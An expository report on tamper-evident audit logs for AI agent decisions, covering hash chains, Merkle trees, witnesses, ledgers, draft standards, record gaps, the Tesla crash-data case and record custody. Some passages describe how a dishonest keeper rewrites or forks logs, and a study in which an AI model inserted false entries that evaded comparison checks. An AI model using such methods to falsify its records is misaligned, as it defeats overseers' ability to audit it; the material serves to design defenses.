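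Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, point out that cryptography cannot stop somebody from deleting log entries, and that only physical media such as write-once discs and paper printouts can. A tamper-evident log exposes the deletion, but only if the machine keeping the log eventually reports to another machine that investigators trust.

### A hash chain

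In a hash chain, the recorder computes a fingerprint for each entry from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ entry_i)

H is the hash function, and ‖ means that the recorder joins the two pieces of data before hashing them. The first entry has no predecessor, so the recorder uses a fixed value for h_0, such as a row of zeros. Each fingerprint therefore depends on every entry up to that point.

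Suppose the insurer's log holds four entries. The fingerprints here are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Position | Entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after a change to entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Laptop claim, paid 180 dollars | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | Phone claim, paid 240 dollars automatically | a94f | 03bd |
| 3 | Luggage claim, refused | 5e20 | c871 |
| 4 | Bicycle claim, paid 95 dollars | d1b6 | 4f9a |

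An employee wants the payment on the lapsed policy to look like a human mistake, so he changes "automatically" in entry 2 to "after approval by an adjuster". An auditor who recomputes the chain gets 03bd for that entry, but the log contains a94f. If the employee replaces a94f with 03bd, entry 2 passes the test but entry 3 fails, because the recorder computed entry 3's value, 5e20, from a94f. Deleting entry 2 or swapping it with entry 3 also breaks the chain.

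A harmless change of format, such as storing the sum 240 as 240.00, also changes a record's hash. Recorders therefore need one fixed way of writing each value, or a log nobody has tampered with could fail its audit after a software update.

### Rebuilding the chain or cutting off its end

The employee can hide his change to entry 2 by recomputing the fingerprints of entries 2, 3 and 4 and storing the new values, which makes the log consistent again. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, a draft logging format for AI agents, estimates that formatting and hashing a record takes about 0.11 milliseconds. At that speed, the employee could rebuild nine days of the insurer's log, or 90,000 entries, in about ten seconds.

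He can remove the most recent entries even more easily. If he deletes entries 3 and 4, entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain, and nothing in it shows that it was once longer.

Signing each entry stops only forgers who don't have the private key, and anyone who controls the recorder can usually use that key to sign a false history. To protect old entries, the recorder has to destroy the keys that sealed them or send a hash of the entries somewhere the forger cannot reach.

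### Keys that the recorder erases

Schneier and Kelsey's method replaces the key after every entry. The recorder and a trusted machine elsewhere, perhaps at the regulator, begin with the same secret key, A_1. The recorder uses it to compute a seal on the first entry's fingerprint. (The seal is a message authentication code, which works like a signature except that the same secret key both makes and checks it.) The recorder then derives the next key by hashing the old one,

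A_(j+1) = H(A_j),

and permanently erases A_j.

A hash cannot feasibly be reversed, so an intruder who breaks in after entry 4 finds A_5 but cannot work back to A_2. He can change entry 2 and rebuild the chain, but he cannot make valid seals for the altered fingerprints. The regulator's machine still has A_1, so it can regenerate every key and will detect that the seals no longer match.

The intruder can still delete entries 3 and 4, but he can't replace them because he lacks A_3 and A_4. When the recorder closes a log properly, it writes a sealed final entry and erases the last key. If that entry is missing, either the recorder crashed or the log has lost entries. An intruder who arrives in the brief interval before the recorder erases the current key can also forge the newest entry.

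Once an intruder breaks in, they control what the machine records. Schneier and Kelsey therefore treat the frequency of contact with the trusted machine as an adjustable trade-off. An operator that expected a break-in every minute would need to send its entries at least once a minute. With a fast, permanent and reliable connection, it could send each entry immediately and would not need the scheme.

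The method also lets an auditor read some entries without being able to change any. The recorder encrypts each entry with a separate key, and the trusted machine releases only the keys for the kinds of entry the auditor may see. For example, the insurer could let an outside auditor read phone claims while keeping medical claims unreadable.

These measures protect the entries an honest recorder made before an intruder broke in. They do little against an insurer that was dishonest from the start, because it could have kept a copy of A_1. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes instead that the machine keeping the log can't be trusted, even when it writes the first entry.

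### Checkpoints that leave the building

If the log's keeper may be dishonest, some evidence of its contents must be stored outside the keeper's control. A checkpoint is a signed summary of the whole log at one moment, and for a hash chain it needs only the number of entries and the latest fingerprint. After the bicycle claim, the insurer might send the regulator a signed note that the log has four entries and ends in d1b6. If the employee later rebuilds the chain, it ends in 4f9a and no longer matches the note. If he deletes entries from the end, the insurer cannot produce all four.

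A witness is an independent party that keeps or countersigns checkpoints. It needs little storage and doesn't have to see any claims, so even a competitor could act as one. Publication can serve the same purpose. Crosby and Wallach mention printing the summary in a newspaper, where nobody can change every copy. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that several recorders copy one another's latest fingerprints into their own logs, so that a forger who rewrote one log would have to rewrite the others as well.

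A timestamping service can also sign the checkpoint together with the time. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes this for a gateway that checks AI agents' actions against signed permissions. European law presumes that data with a "qualified" timestamp, one from a provider that meets special legal requirements, has not been changed. In a dispute, the insurer's opponent would therefore have to show that it had.

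Until a checkpoint goes out, the keeper can rewrite everything since the last one. The insurer handles about 417 claims an hour, so an hourly checkpoint could leave that many entries exposed. Racioppi calls the Mandato log "tamper-evident, not tamper-proof, within a checkpoint interval", which seems too generous. Racioppi also concedes that an operator could suppress entries before the next timestamp, and that nobody can detect the loss if no outsider has seen them. The proposed remedies are shorter intervals and countersignatures, but Racioppi has not yet measured their overhead.

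Crosby and Wallach shorten the interval between checkpoints to a single entry. Their log returns each signed checkpoint to whoever submitted the entry, who must immediately pass it on to an auditor. A customer with that checkpoint could prove that the insurer had logged the refusal of a claim, even if the insurer deleted the entry a minute later.

Somebody also has to notice when checkpoints stop arriving. An insurer that has found an embarrassing error might delay the next checkpoint while it edits the log, then blame a network fault. A regulator could set a timetable and require the insurer to explain any missed checkpoint.

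### Merkle trees and short proofs

A hash chain makes checkpoints easy to keep, but checking an entry against one can take a lot of data. To show that the phone claim is in the log, the insurer has to send the auditor every later link up to the checkpoint. Crosby and Wallach calculate that for a randomly chosen entry in a log of 80 million, this averages 40 million hashes, or about 800 megabytes, whereas their own design needs three kilobytes.

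The design uses a Merkle tree, which hashes entries in pairs, then hashes the pairs in pairs, until a single hash remains. For the insurer's four entries, the recorder first computes a hash of each entry, L1 to L4. It then computes

- A = H(L1 ‖ L2)
- B = H(L3 ‖ L4)
- Root = H(A ‖ B)

The root depends on all four entries, so it takes the place of the latest fingerprint in the checkpoint.

To prove that the phone claim is in the log, the insurer gives the auditor entry 2 and the hashes L1 and B. The auditor hashes the entry to get L2, combines it with L1 to get A, and combines A with B to get the root. If the result matches the root in the signed checkpoint, the log contained that exact entry when the insurer issued the checkpoint. The auditor does not need to see the other three claims.

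The proof needs one hash per level because the auditor has already computed the other half of each pair. Each level has half as many hashes as the level below it, so a log of n entries has about log₂(n) levels. A log of a million entries, which the insurer would reach in 100 days, has 20 levels, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The proof therefore contains at most 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Crosby and Wallach's upper limit is 40 hashes because their proofs also trace the path to the newest entry.

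An auditor also needs to know that today's log extends yesterday's. Suppose the regulator holds a checkpoint from when the log had three entries. L3 had no partner yet, so the old root was H(A ‖ L3). The insurer presents the root for four entries, along with A, L3 and L4. The regulator rebuilds the old root from A and L3, and the new root from all three hashes. If both match their checkpoints, the first three entries are unchanged and the insurer has only added to the log.

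This consistency proof is short because one hash can stand for a large block of unchanged entries. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) gives an upper limit of log₂(n) hashes, rounded up, plus one, for a log of n entries. For a million entries, that is at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes. The document specifies public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, probably the best-known use of these trees. It also puts one marker in front of each entry and a different one in front of each pair of hashes before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

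Crosby and Wallach extend the tree so that an auditor can search it and detect missing results. The recorder labels each branch with a summary of the entries below it, such as the largest payment, and includes the label in the hashes. An auditor who asks for all payments above 200 dollars receives the matching entries, plus proof that every branch left out has a maximum of 200 dollars or less. The insurer therefore can't omit a matching payment without detection. This is especially useful for delayed audit, because auditors often want every case of one kind. But the recorder has to add the labels from the beginning, and an entry with a false amount will still carry a false label.

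These calculations reveal tampering only if someone performs them. Crosby and Wallach stress that a keeper that knows nobody will examine a checkpoint can falsify the entries under it without risk. An auditor doesn't need to examine every checkpoint, however. If the auditor checks a random tenth of them, an operator that falsifies one checkpoint has a 90% chance of escaping detection, but an operator that falsifies 50 has a chance of only 0.9⁵⁰, or about half a percent.

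### Two versions of the same log

A dishonest keeper can also keep two logs. Suppose the insurer has wrongly refused 1,000 claims and wants to hide them from the regulator. It cannot leave them out of the log altogether, because the customers may demand proof that their refusals are on record. So it shows customers a log that contains the refusals and shows the regulator a log that doesn't. Each log has its own checkpoints, and every proof is valid within its own log. Engineers call this a split view or a fork.

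Customers and the regulator can compare checkpoints to find out whether the insurer has shown them different histories. If two checkpoints give the same number of entries but different roots, the insurer has signed two histories. If the numbers differ, the regulator can ask for a consistency proof, which the insurer can't produce if the histories conflict. Two conflicting checkpoints signed with the same key are also evidence that a court can verify without trusting the customer or the regulator.

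Someone has to compare the checkpoints, though. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a certificate log could show different people different versions, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. They mention that users could exchange checkpoints, a practice known as gossip, but leave the method to others. Few insurance customers would think to exchange checkpoints.

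Witnesses can do the comparing for them. A speaker at FOSDEM (2025), a conference on open-source software, explained how this works in Sigsum, a public log for detecting rogue signatures. The log sends its witnesses its latest state and a consistency proof from the previous one. A witness countersigns only if the proof shows that all older entries are still there. The log then attaches the countersignatures to its proofs, and users can refuse any proof without them.

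A witness's first countersignature on a log means little, because the witness has no earlier checkpoint to compare it with. After that, an honest witness that has signed the version shown to customers will refuse to sign the different version shown to the regulator. But the insurer might send each version to a different witness, so one countersignature is not enough.

Suppose readers accept a checkpoint only if at least k of n witnesses have countersigned it. To get both versions accepted, the insurer needs two groups of k witnesses, which must share at least 2k − n members. Every shared member has signed two conflicting histories and so must be dishonest. With five witnesses and a threshold of four, the groups share at least three members, so the insurer would have to corrupt three of the five. With a threshold of three, corrupting one could be enough.

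### Agent Flight Recorder

Several projects have applied these methods to AI agents in 2026. *Agent Flight Recorder*, which appeared in September, describes a prototype of about 1,500 lines of code. Each record has eight parts, covering the action the model proposed, the rules applied, any human approval, what actually ran, what changed as a result, the information used, the software versions and any delegation from another agent. The record leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because it varies between models and partly because providers may forbid logging it.

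The recorder links the events in a hash chain. After every 100 events, a batch called an epoch, it builds a Merkle tree with root M_t. It then links this root to the previous epoch:

R_t = H(M_t ‖ R_(t−1))

Deleting a whole epoch therefore breaks the link to the next one. The recorder publishes R_t on a public ledger, a database that many computers maintain jointly so that no single party can rewrite it. The events stay off the ledger, and the recorder can encrypt each one with a separate key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand then receives only three keys, but a court that obtained the key for the epoch could decrypt every event in it.

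The researchers tampered with ten positions in a log of 10,000 events and counted how often each set of protections revealed it:

| Tampering | Hash chain | Chain and trees | Chain, trees and public ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleted entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordered entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed changes to the last entry because there was no later entry to check it against. The trees detected these changes because they had already fixed the contents of the batch. The percentages for both the chain and the trees are too high for a dishonest keeper, though. The simulated forger left the later hashes unchanged, but a keeper could rebuild both the chain and the trees, and every change would then go undetected unless someone checked the published roots.

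Recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes, compared with 272 bytes for an ordinary log. The fixed fields also made the log easier to search. When the researchers looked for one safety check, a text search of the ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of the structured log returned only the correct one. However, an ordinary log is a weak baseline, and the researchers wrote both the incidents and the questions themselves.

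### The IETF draft

Sharif has submitted *Agent Audit Trail* to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. The August 2026 version is a work in progress and has no official standing. The draft defines a common format with twelve required fields, so that an auditor could read logs from different suppliers with the same software. Each record includes the SHA-256 hash of the previous record.

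The draft is unusually specific about when the recorder writes. If a rule blocks an action, the recorder has to log the refusal before the action would have run, since an entry written afterwards can't show that the rule was in force at the time. For payments by systems that European law classes as high-risk, the draft requires one record of the authorisation before the payment and another of the result afterwards, so an insurer using this format would log the phone claim twice.

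The draft requires little protection, however. It makes signatures and outside timestamps optional and includes neither Merkle trees nor witnesses. It recommends, but doesn't require, that a component independent of the agent write the records and that a compliance team or outside auditor control an append-only copy. An insurer could meet the mandatory rules with a chain that its own staff could rebuild in seconds.

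The chain also restarts with each session, which is one bounded run of an agent's work, so deleting a whole session leaves the other chains intact. Each session should end with a hash that covers all its records, and Sharif recommends storing that hash in a separate system. The stored hash would reveal that a session had been deleted, but an insurer that ignores this advice could delete one undetected. Cutting off the end of a session is also easy to disguise as a crash, because the draft allows crashed sessions to have no closing record.

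European privacy law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but deleting an entry breaks the chain. The draft would replace the deleted entry with a "tombstone", a record that gives the reason for the deletion and keeps the hash of the original, so that checking software can accept the break. The auditor can see that a record is missing but has to trust the stated reason. Nobody can check the date or the type of action on the tombstone either, because the old hash covered the full original record, which the insurer has destroyed. A regulator could reduce the risk of abuse by requiring outside approval for each tombstone.

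Other designs also lack independent witnesses. *Right to History* (2026), one of the closest to the certificate logs, applies the same kind of Merkle tree to the actions that AI agents take on a computer's operating system. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes signed receipts for decisions about what an AI may do. The keys for checking the receipts are held outside the system, and batches are linked in sequence. The design has no witnesses and no exchange of checkpoints, so the paper calls it a local evidence mechanism.

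### When a public ledger helps

*Agent Flight Recorder* recommends publishing checkpoints on a ledger for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on anyone neutral. Using a witness or a timestamping service requires the parties to agree beforehand on whom to trust, whereas anyone who has a ledger entry and its proof can check them against a public record that will outlast the operator. The paper accepts that a company checking its own work needs only a hash chain on write-once storage, and that parties who have already agreed on an auditor may do better with a shared log or a timestamping service.

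Such a dispute might arise if the insurer's agent hired a repair company's agent in another country and each company blamed the other for a wrong order. A ledger could also reassure customers who suspect that the regulator has chosen witnesses friendly to the insurer.

On the cheaper ledgers built on top of Ethereum, a large public ledger, publishing a root for every 100 events costs 2.30 dollars per 100,000 events at the prices the researchers assumed. With one event per claim, the insurer would pay about 23 cents a day and leave its entries exposed for up to 14 minutes. On Ethereum itself, it would pay about 690 dollars a day. Many of the cheaper ledgers depend on a single operator to order transactions. If that operator fails, new checkpoints may be delayed, but the old ones remain valid.

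Even with a ledger, readers must agree on which address belongs to the recorder. An insurer that gave customers one address and the regulator another could keep publishing two different logs. The regulator can prevent this by printing the official address in the insurer's licence, but it could just as easily print the names of five witnesses there. The researchers did not test their ledger against witnesses or timestamps, so they have no measurements showing that it works better. For an insurer with a single regulator, a ledger adds little to five independent witnesses, although at 23 cents a day it would be a cheap backup.

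## What an intact record can still leave out, and who should hold it

A log can pass every cryptographic check and still mislead an auditor, because the recorder may have left things out or written something false. Five honest witnesses can confirm only that nobody has changed the insurer's log since the recorder wrote it.

### Events that never reached the log

*Hearsay* added a hash chain to the record kept by the software that runs a coding agent, then had the software write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs, because a hash chain protects whatever the recorder writes, whether or not it is true.

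Records also lose material when nobody intends to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, accepts only one action at a time. If the model requests more than one, the program rejects the reply and prompts the model again, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. Researchers found rejected replies missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with one model, and all 19 records looked complete.

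Careful reading helps only a little. The researchers copied 115 records, altered one place in each copy, and mixed the copies with the originals. The AI reader with the fewest false alarms spotted 49% of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Human readers, voting in groups of three, spotted 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

*Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a software developer's post on an EU forum, recommends numbering log entries in sequence and adding a marker at the end, so that an auditor who finds entries 0 and 2 knows that 1 is missing. But an action that bypasses the recorder never gets a number, so it leaves no gap in the sequence.

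*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that sealing a log cannot reveal actions that were never logged. In a given month, an agent might send two emails, both with a person's approval, or it might also send a third without approval and not log it. The log is identical in both cases, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict. Either "a person approved every email" or "someone broke the rule" would be wrong in one of the cases, so the auditor can soundly conclude only that the log is not enough to decide. Signatures and outside checkpoints don't help, because they cover the same entries in both cases.

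### False inputs and false reasons

Suppose a clerk types the wrong expiry date into the insurer's policy database. The AI reads that date correctly and pays a claim on a lapsed policy. The recorder accurately logs the date the AI read, the rule and the payment, even though the insurer did not owe the money.

In an experiment of this kind in *Hearsay*, the researchers changed the result of a failing software test to a pass before it reached either the agent or its record. An independent log of the model's traffic then contained the false result too. A separate log of the programs that had run on the computer still held the test's exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure. That code revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. The insurer's auditor similarly needs evidence from outside the database, such as the policy document the customer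 signed.

A stated reason can also be false. A language model writes its explanation the same way it writes any other text, so the explanation may not match what produced the decision. He and Yu's control layer compares an agent's reason with live readings. This can catch a reason that contradicts the facts, but an accurate reason may still not be why the agent acted.

In US consumer credit, text hidden in an applicant's document can lead a lender to break the law. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, point out that when a lender refuses credit, its reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered". If the hidden text steers the AI, the lender may unknowingly give wrong reasons.

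When a reason is recorded also matters. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) draws on US administrative law, under which courts judge an agency on the grounds it gave when it acted and distrust reasons it supplies later. A reader cannot tell whether a later explanation is honest or a rationalisation. Recording the reason at the moment of decision removes that doubt, though the reason may still be wrong. An auditor can test it by giving the AI a copy of the claim with one fact changed. If the recorded reason for refusing a claim is water damage, but the AI still refuses it when the damage is removed from the file, the damage was probably not the cause.

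### What a later auditor needs to find

Guda and his co-authors are consultants who deployed AI agents to check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. Logs recorded the agents' use of tools, but nobody could trace the entries to particular applicants. An outdated policy had also stayed in the document store the agents searched, so the agents demanded checks some customers no longer needed. Internal audit exposed these problems, but simulated attacks did not. Guda and his colleagues now want every step in a case to carry the same case number, and every decision to show which version of the policy applied.

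*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers log inputs, tool calls and their settings, outputs, outcomes and the plans an agent rejected. Brandes starts instead from what a reader has to do with the record, which is to explain the decision, see its limits, repeat it and challenge it. That leads to ten questions, shown here with answers for an invented luggage claim that the insurer refused:

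| Question | Answer in the record |
|---|---|
| Who asserted what? | The customer says an airline lost her 300-dollar suitcase |
| Why was the answer not obvious? | The receipt is in another person's name |
| What material did the decision use? | Claim form, receipt, airline's letter, policy |
| Who or what decided? | Version 4.1 of the AI, under the standing approval for small claims |
| Which rule applied, and how? | The claimant must own the item, and the receipt did not show that she did |
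| What was the result, and how far does it extend? | Refusal of this claim only |
| What does the result not establish? | That the customer committed fraud |
| What must remain true for it to stand? | No better proof of ownership arrives |
| Can anyone repeat the decision? | The ownership rule, yes; the AI's reading of the receipt, perhaps not |
| Where and on what grounds can she challenge it? | At the complaints desk, with new proof, within 60 days |

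The seventh answer is easy to leave out and could matter a great deal to the customer if another insurer later sees the refusal.

Software can check that a record has all its sections, but not that their contents are useful. Brandes planted single defects in three invented records to make 164 faulty versions. The format check rejected the 51 that lacked a required section and accepted the other 113. It also accepted a record whose claim, rule, limits and route of challenge were all blank. Brandes also examined 25 real records, which were published statements giving online platforms' reasons for restricting something a user posted. In 18 of them, the platform's own text did not explain why the item fell under the rule. A language model did the grading and Brandes checked it.

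Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, measured what a fuller record adds. Brain API is a control program that takes a goal, considers several ways of reaching it, removes those that policy forbids and picks one of the rest. It saves the options, the reasons for each rejection and the final choice. Chernov compared this record with an ordinary admission log, which holds one proposal and the verdict on it, and asked six questions of each:

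| Question | Full decision record | Admission log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system admit the request? | Yes | Yes |
| Which option served it? | Yes | No |
| What else did the system consider? | Yes | No |
| Why did it reject each rejected option? | Yes | Yes |
| Was a compliant alternative available? | Yes | No |
| Can an auditor re-derive the decision? | Yes | No |

The score of six to two held across ten decisions, but Chernov chose the questions, and several concern alternatives that an admission system never receives. The prototype also doesn't record the circumstances at the time of the decision, and none of the six questions covers them. An insurer's record could omit the photograph of the phone and still score six out of six. Re-deriving the choice shows only that the program picked the best option among those it had marked as permitted. An auditor would need the rules and the inputs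 to find out whether it had marked them correctly.

### Comparing the log with other people's records

An auditor can find events that the recorder missed only by checking a record that somebody else wrote. Zhao gives the example of a firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. The agent's log is signed, hash-chained and valid, and it lists three emails with attachments. The firm's mail gateway, which every outgoing message must pass through, lists four. Comparing the two records shows that they differ, but not why. The agent may have bypassed its own log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have sent the extra email from the agent's account.

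The comparison has to run in both directions to catch events that the gateway recorded but the agent's log omits, and events in the agent's log that the agent may have invented. In the most demanding trial in *Hearsay*, with comparison rules fixed before the runs began, an outside ledger exposed 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones. The researchers also gave an AI model the rules and asked it to insert false entries that would escape notice. All 65 attempts with new wording failed, but all 35 that copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record succeeded. A stricter rule, under which each event in the ledger can match only one entry, stopped all 50 attempts in the second round but also flagged two of 21 clean records from one program.

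The insurer could compare its payments with its bank's statements. A refusal moves no money, however, so the bank can't help with the errors that hurt customers most. For those, the auditor needs a count of incoming claims from someone other than the insurer, such as the company that runs its web form, and can then check that

claims received = paid + refused + still open.

If 10,000 claims arrived and the log shows 8,700 paid, 1,100 refused and 150 open, then 50 are missing.

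Disproving a sweeping claim takes much less evidence than supporting one. A single email missing from a complete list of approvals disproves the firm's statement that a person approves every email. To support the statement, the auditor has to match every email to an approval and rule out any emails that bypassed the gateway. Zhao would report a lost approval log as a failure in its own right, but would not count it as proof that nobody approved the emails. That seems right, provided the regulator penalises such losses, because otherwise an operator with something to hide would have a reason to lose the log.

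Few operators could make these comparisons with their current tools. For *Hearsay*, two AI models examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, and neither found a framework that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

### Running the decision again

Replay means feeding the recorded inputs through the same rules and comparing the new verdicts with the recorded ones. Fixed rules give the same verdict for the same inputs, so any difference points to a changed rule, a changed input or a false entry. He and Yu replayed the 7,500 actions that their control layer had allowed in its simulated test, and all the verdicts matched. They didn't report replaying the refusals.

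Each entry in their ledger has the form

C_t = ⟨i, J, E, a, H(c), H(C_(t−1))⟩,

where i is the AI's proposal, J its reason, E the verdict, a the action taken and c the circumstances at the time. The last item links the entry to the one before. The ledger therefore holds only a hash of the circumstances, and replay needs the circumstances themselves. The operator has to keep them somewhere else, because a hash can confirm that a copy is genuine but can't recreate a lost one.

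This replay starts from the AI's proposal and doesn't rerun the AI. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so He and Yu assume that the same input can produce different proposals. Even without randomness, tiny rounding differences between computers can change which of two closely matched words the model picks, and with it the rest of the text. If the insurer's AI reads the suitcase receipt differently on a second run, that alone doesn't show that anyone falsified the first.

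The simplest remedy is to save the model's exact output and have another party keep a copy. *Hearsay* compared 708 calls in its ledger with the model provider's stored copies, and every one matched byte for byte. Without such a copy, an auditor who has the same version of the model can feed it the recorded input and output and calculate how likely the model was to choose each word. Text from a different model should contain choices that the approved one would almost never make. This test tolerates small rounding differences, but somebody has to preserve the old model, and an output that passes can still misread the receipt.

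An auditor can also run the same claim a hundred times. If the AI refuses it 97 times, the recorded refusal is plausible. If the AI refuses it only 50 times, the record may still be accurate, but the insurer has been deciding claims almost at random.

### The crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

All these methods assume the auditor can get the records. A lawsuit over a crash in Florida shows what can happen when the company under suspicion holds them.

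On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a parked car in Key Largo while the Tesla's driver was looking for a dropped phone. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the parked car. Thadani and Siddiqui of *The Washington Post* later pieced together what happened to the data (*Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*). Immediately after the crash, the Tesla uploaded a "collision snapshot" showing what its cameras had detected. The company's servers confirmed receipt, and the car marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. A Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company probably took steps later to delete the copy in its central database.

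The police had the car's computers but couldn't read them. About two months after the crash, an investigator took them to a Tesla service centre, where a technician copied some data and told him it was corrupted. When the victims' lawyers asked for the snapshot in 2023, Tesla said it couldn't find one. In 2024 the lawyers got the computers from the police and hired a hacker, who found the snapshot within minutes in a copy of the memory. He also found the message confirming that Tesla had received it.

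The *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions*, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida in April 2025, stated that Tesla "possessed the snapshot package on its servers all along". The victims' side alleged a deliberate cover-up. Tesla called it an honest mistake, saying it had searched its indexes for the car's identifiers and found nothing. Judge Beth Bloom did not find enough evidence of intent, but ordered Tesla to repay what the other side had spent recovering the data.

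That August, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about 243 million dollars, including 200 million in punitive damages. Tesla (2025) asked for a new trial, arguing that the evidence about its handling of data had inflamed the jury and had no bearing on whether the car was defective. The judge let the verdict stand in February 2026, and Insurance Journal (2026) reported that Tesla was expected to appeal.

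The families waited more than five years for the data, whether Tesla hid it or mislaid it. A hash chain on Tesla's servers would not have helped them, because nobody outside the company could inspect those servers. A second copy in police storage did help, as did a receipt that Tesla's servers had sent to a machine Tesla no longer held. If the car had also sent a regulator a 32-byte hash of the snapshot, the hash would have shown in 2019 that the data existed, but the regulator would still have needed a full copy to see what the cameras recorded.

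### Operator, independent holder or regulator

Each possible holder has different weaknesses:

| Holder | Secrecy | Cost | Capture | If someone breaks in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Data stay where they already are | Lowest | Can delay, lose or edit its own evidence | Exposes one operator |
| Independent holder | One more company could read the data | Storage, security and staff | May favor the client that pays it | May expose many clients |
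| Regulator | Officials could read everything | Falls on taxpayers or a levy | May protect the industry or its own past approvals | Could expose the whole industry |

Operators usually keep their own records. *BioFirewall* (2026), a system that screens the work of AI agents for biological hazards, acknowledges as a weakness that one administrator controls both its log and the program that verifies it. The software can send checkpoints to an outside store, but its developers don't run one. Court orders are a slow substitute for outside custody. In a Florida case, a judge found in October 2025 that Tesla had shown wilful or deliberate disregard for two orders from 2023 (CleanTechnica, 2025).

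An independent holder needn't be expensive. If each of the insurer's records takes two megabytes, including its photograph, a year of records takes 7.3 terabytes and fits on one large hard drive. Most of the cost would come from guarding the data and answering requests. Keeping the holder independent is harder. A company that the insurer hires and can dismiss has a reason to be slow with awkward requests, so the regulator should choose the holder or at least approve any dismissal.

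Operators would find the regulator harder to obstruct than any other record holder, but a store of every insurer's medical letters and bank details would be an obvious target for thieves. Constant official access may also change what people write down. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom said colleagues had adjusted the timing and content of records, or falsified them, because the records were meant for accountability.

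Splitting the job avoids the worst of these problems. The insurer could keep its readable records and send an encrypted copy to an independent holder each day, while the regulator kept the checkpoints and the decryption keys. A thief would then have to break into both the holder and the regulator to read the copies, and the regulator could get a record without the insurer's help. Since the insurer could send unreadable files, the regulator should open a few at random each month. It also needs the software and instructions for reading them, or, like the police in Florida, it will hold evidence that only the suspect can read.

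### Deleting personal data

Keeping more copies for longer also means holding more personal data. The record of the luggage claim contains the customer's name, address and travel plans. If she uses her right to erasure under European law, the insurer can refuse while another law requires it to keep the data or while it needs the data for a legal claim, but those exceptions eventually lapse.

The usual solution is to keep personal details out of the permanent log. The recorder stores them in an ordinary database and writes only their hash into the chain. When the insurer deletes the details, the hash remains and the chain still verifies, so the log doesn't need a tombstone to explain a broken link.

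A plain hash can give away what it was meant to hide. If the insurer hashed a ten-digit policy number, there would be only ten billion possibilities, and a computer that tried a billion a second would find the right one within ten seconds. The recorder should therefore add a long random number r and log

c = H(r ‖ record).

The insurer stores r with the record and deletes both together. After that, even someone who guesses the record correctly can't confirm the guess. While r exists, the hash may still count as personal data, because someone could use it to link the entry to the customer.

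Deletion has to reach every copy of a record. Encryption helps because destroying the only key makes all the encrypted copies unreadable at once. The fields that stay in the log need care too, because an exact time and an unusual sum can identify a person without a name. Zhao advises limiting the second party's record to the fields needed for the comparison, and restricting who may see it and for how long.

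Once the details are deleted, the hash still proves that a record existed by a certain date, but nobody can use it to judge whether the refusal was fair. The customer could still do so if the insurer had sent her the record and r with its decision, because she could recompute the hash and show that her copy was genuine. The insurer might welcome early deletion. If it erased its files after six months and a customer complained after eighteen, the log would prove only that a record had existed. The regulator should therefore set the earliest deletion date, late enough to allow for audits and complaints, and freeze any record under dispute.

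## What recording and checking cost in time

The insurer paid the phone claim two seconds after it arrived. Stronger safeguards could delay payment while the recorder saves its entry, software checks the decision, or a person looks at it. A delayed audit also requires a good record, so an insurer that drops its release gate saves the time spent on checking but not on recording.

### Delays measured in agent systems

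Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, the gate they tested, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 consecutive actions, and more than 23.1 milliseconds for one action in a hundred. Those times cover reading the proposed action, sending it to the gate, testing it against the rules and returning the verdict. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so a customer would not notice the delay.

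The control layer that He and Yu built for cloud systems took a median of 12.4 milliseconds to process each proposal in a test of 10,000 simulated proposals on a rented server, and 95% finished within 21.7 milliseconds. Looking up the real state of the system took 2.1 milliseconds, applying the operator's policy took 6.8, and comparing the AI's reason with live readings took 2.3. Hashing the log entry and formatting it for storage took 1.2 milliseconds, about a tenth of the total, although that figure may not include time spent waiting for a disk.

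*A Blockchain-Monitored Agentic AI Architecture for Trusted Perception–Reasoning–Action Pipelines* (Jan, Razzaqi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that cannot act until a private ledger, run by a small group of computers, has approved and stored its proposal. Over 50 trials with simulated hospital, stock-control and traffic systems, a full cycle averaged 1.82 seconds with the ledger and 1.42 without it. The ledger step took 350 to 450 milliseconds and the AI's reasoning 900 to 1,200. Because the ledger step includes checking each proposal against policy, these figures don't show how long recording alone took. The ledger also cut capacity from about 55 transactions a second to 45, and requests began to queue once more than 50 agents were running.

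Gates that consult another language model are likely to add seconds of delay, because each validator takes time to respond. A panel of validators can run in parallel, but the gate must still hold the output until enough votes arrive.

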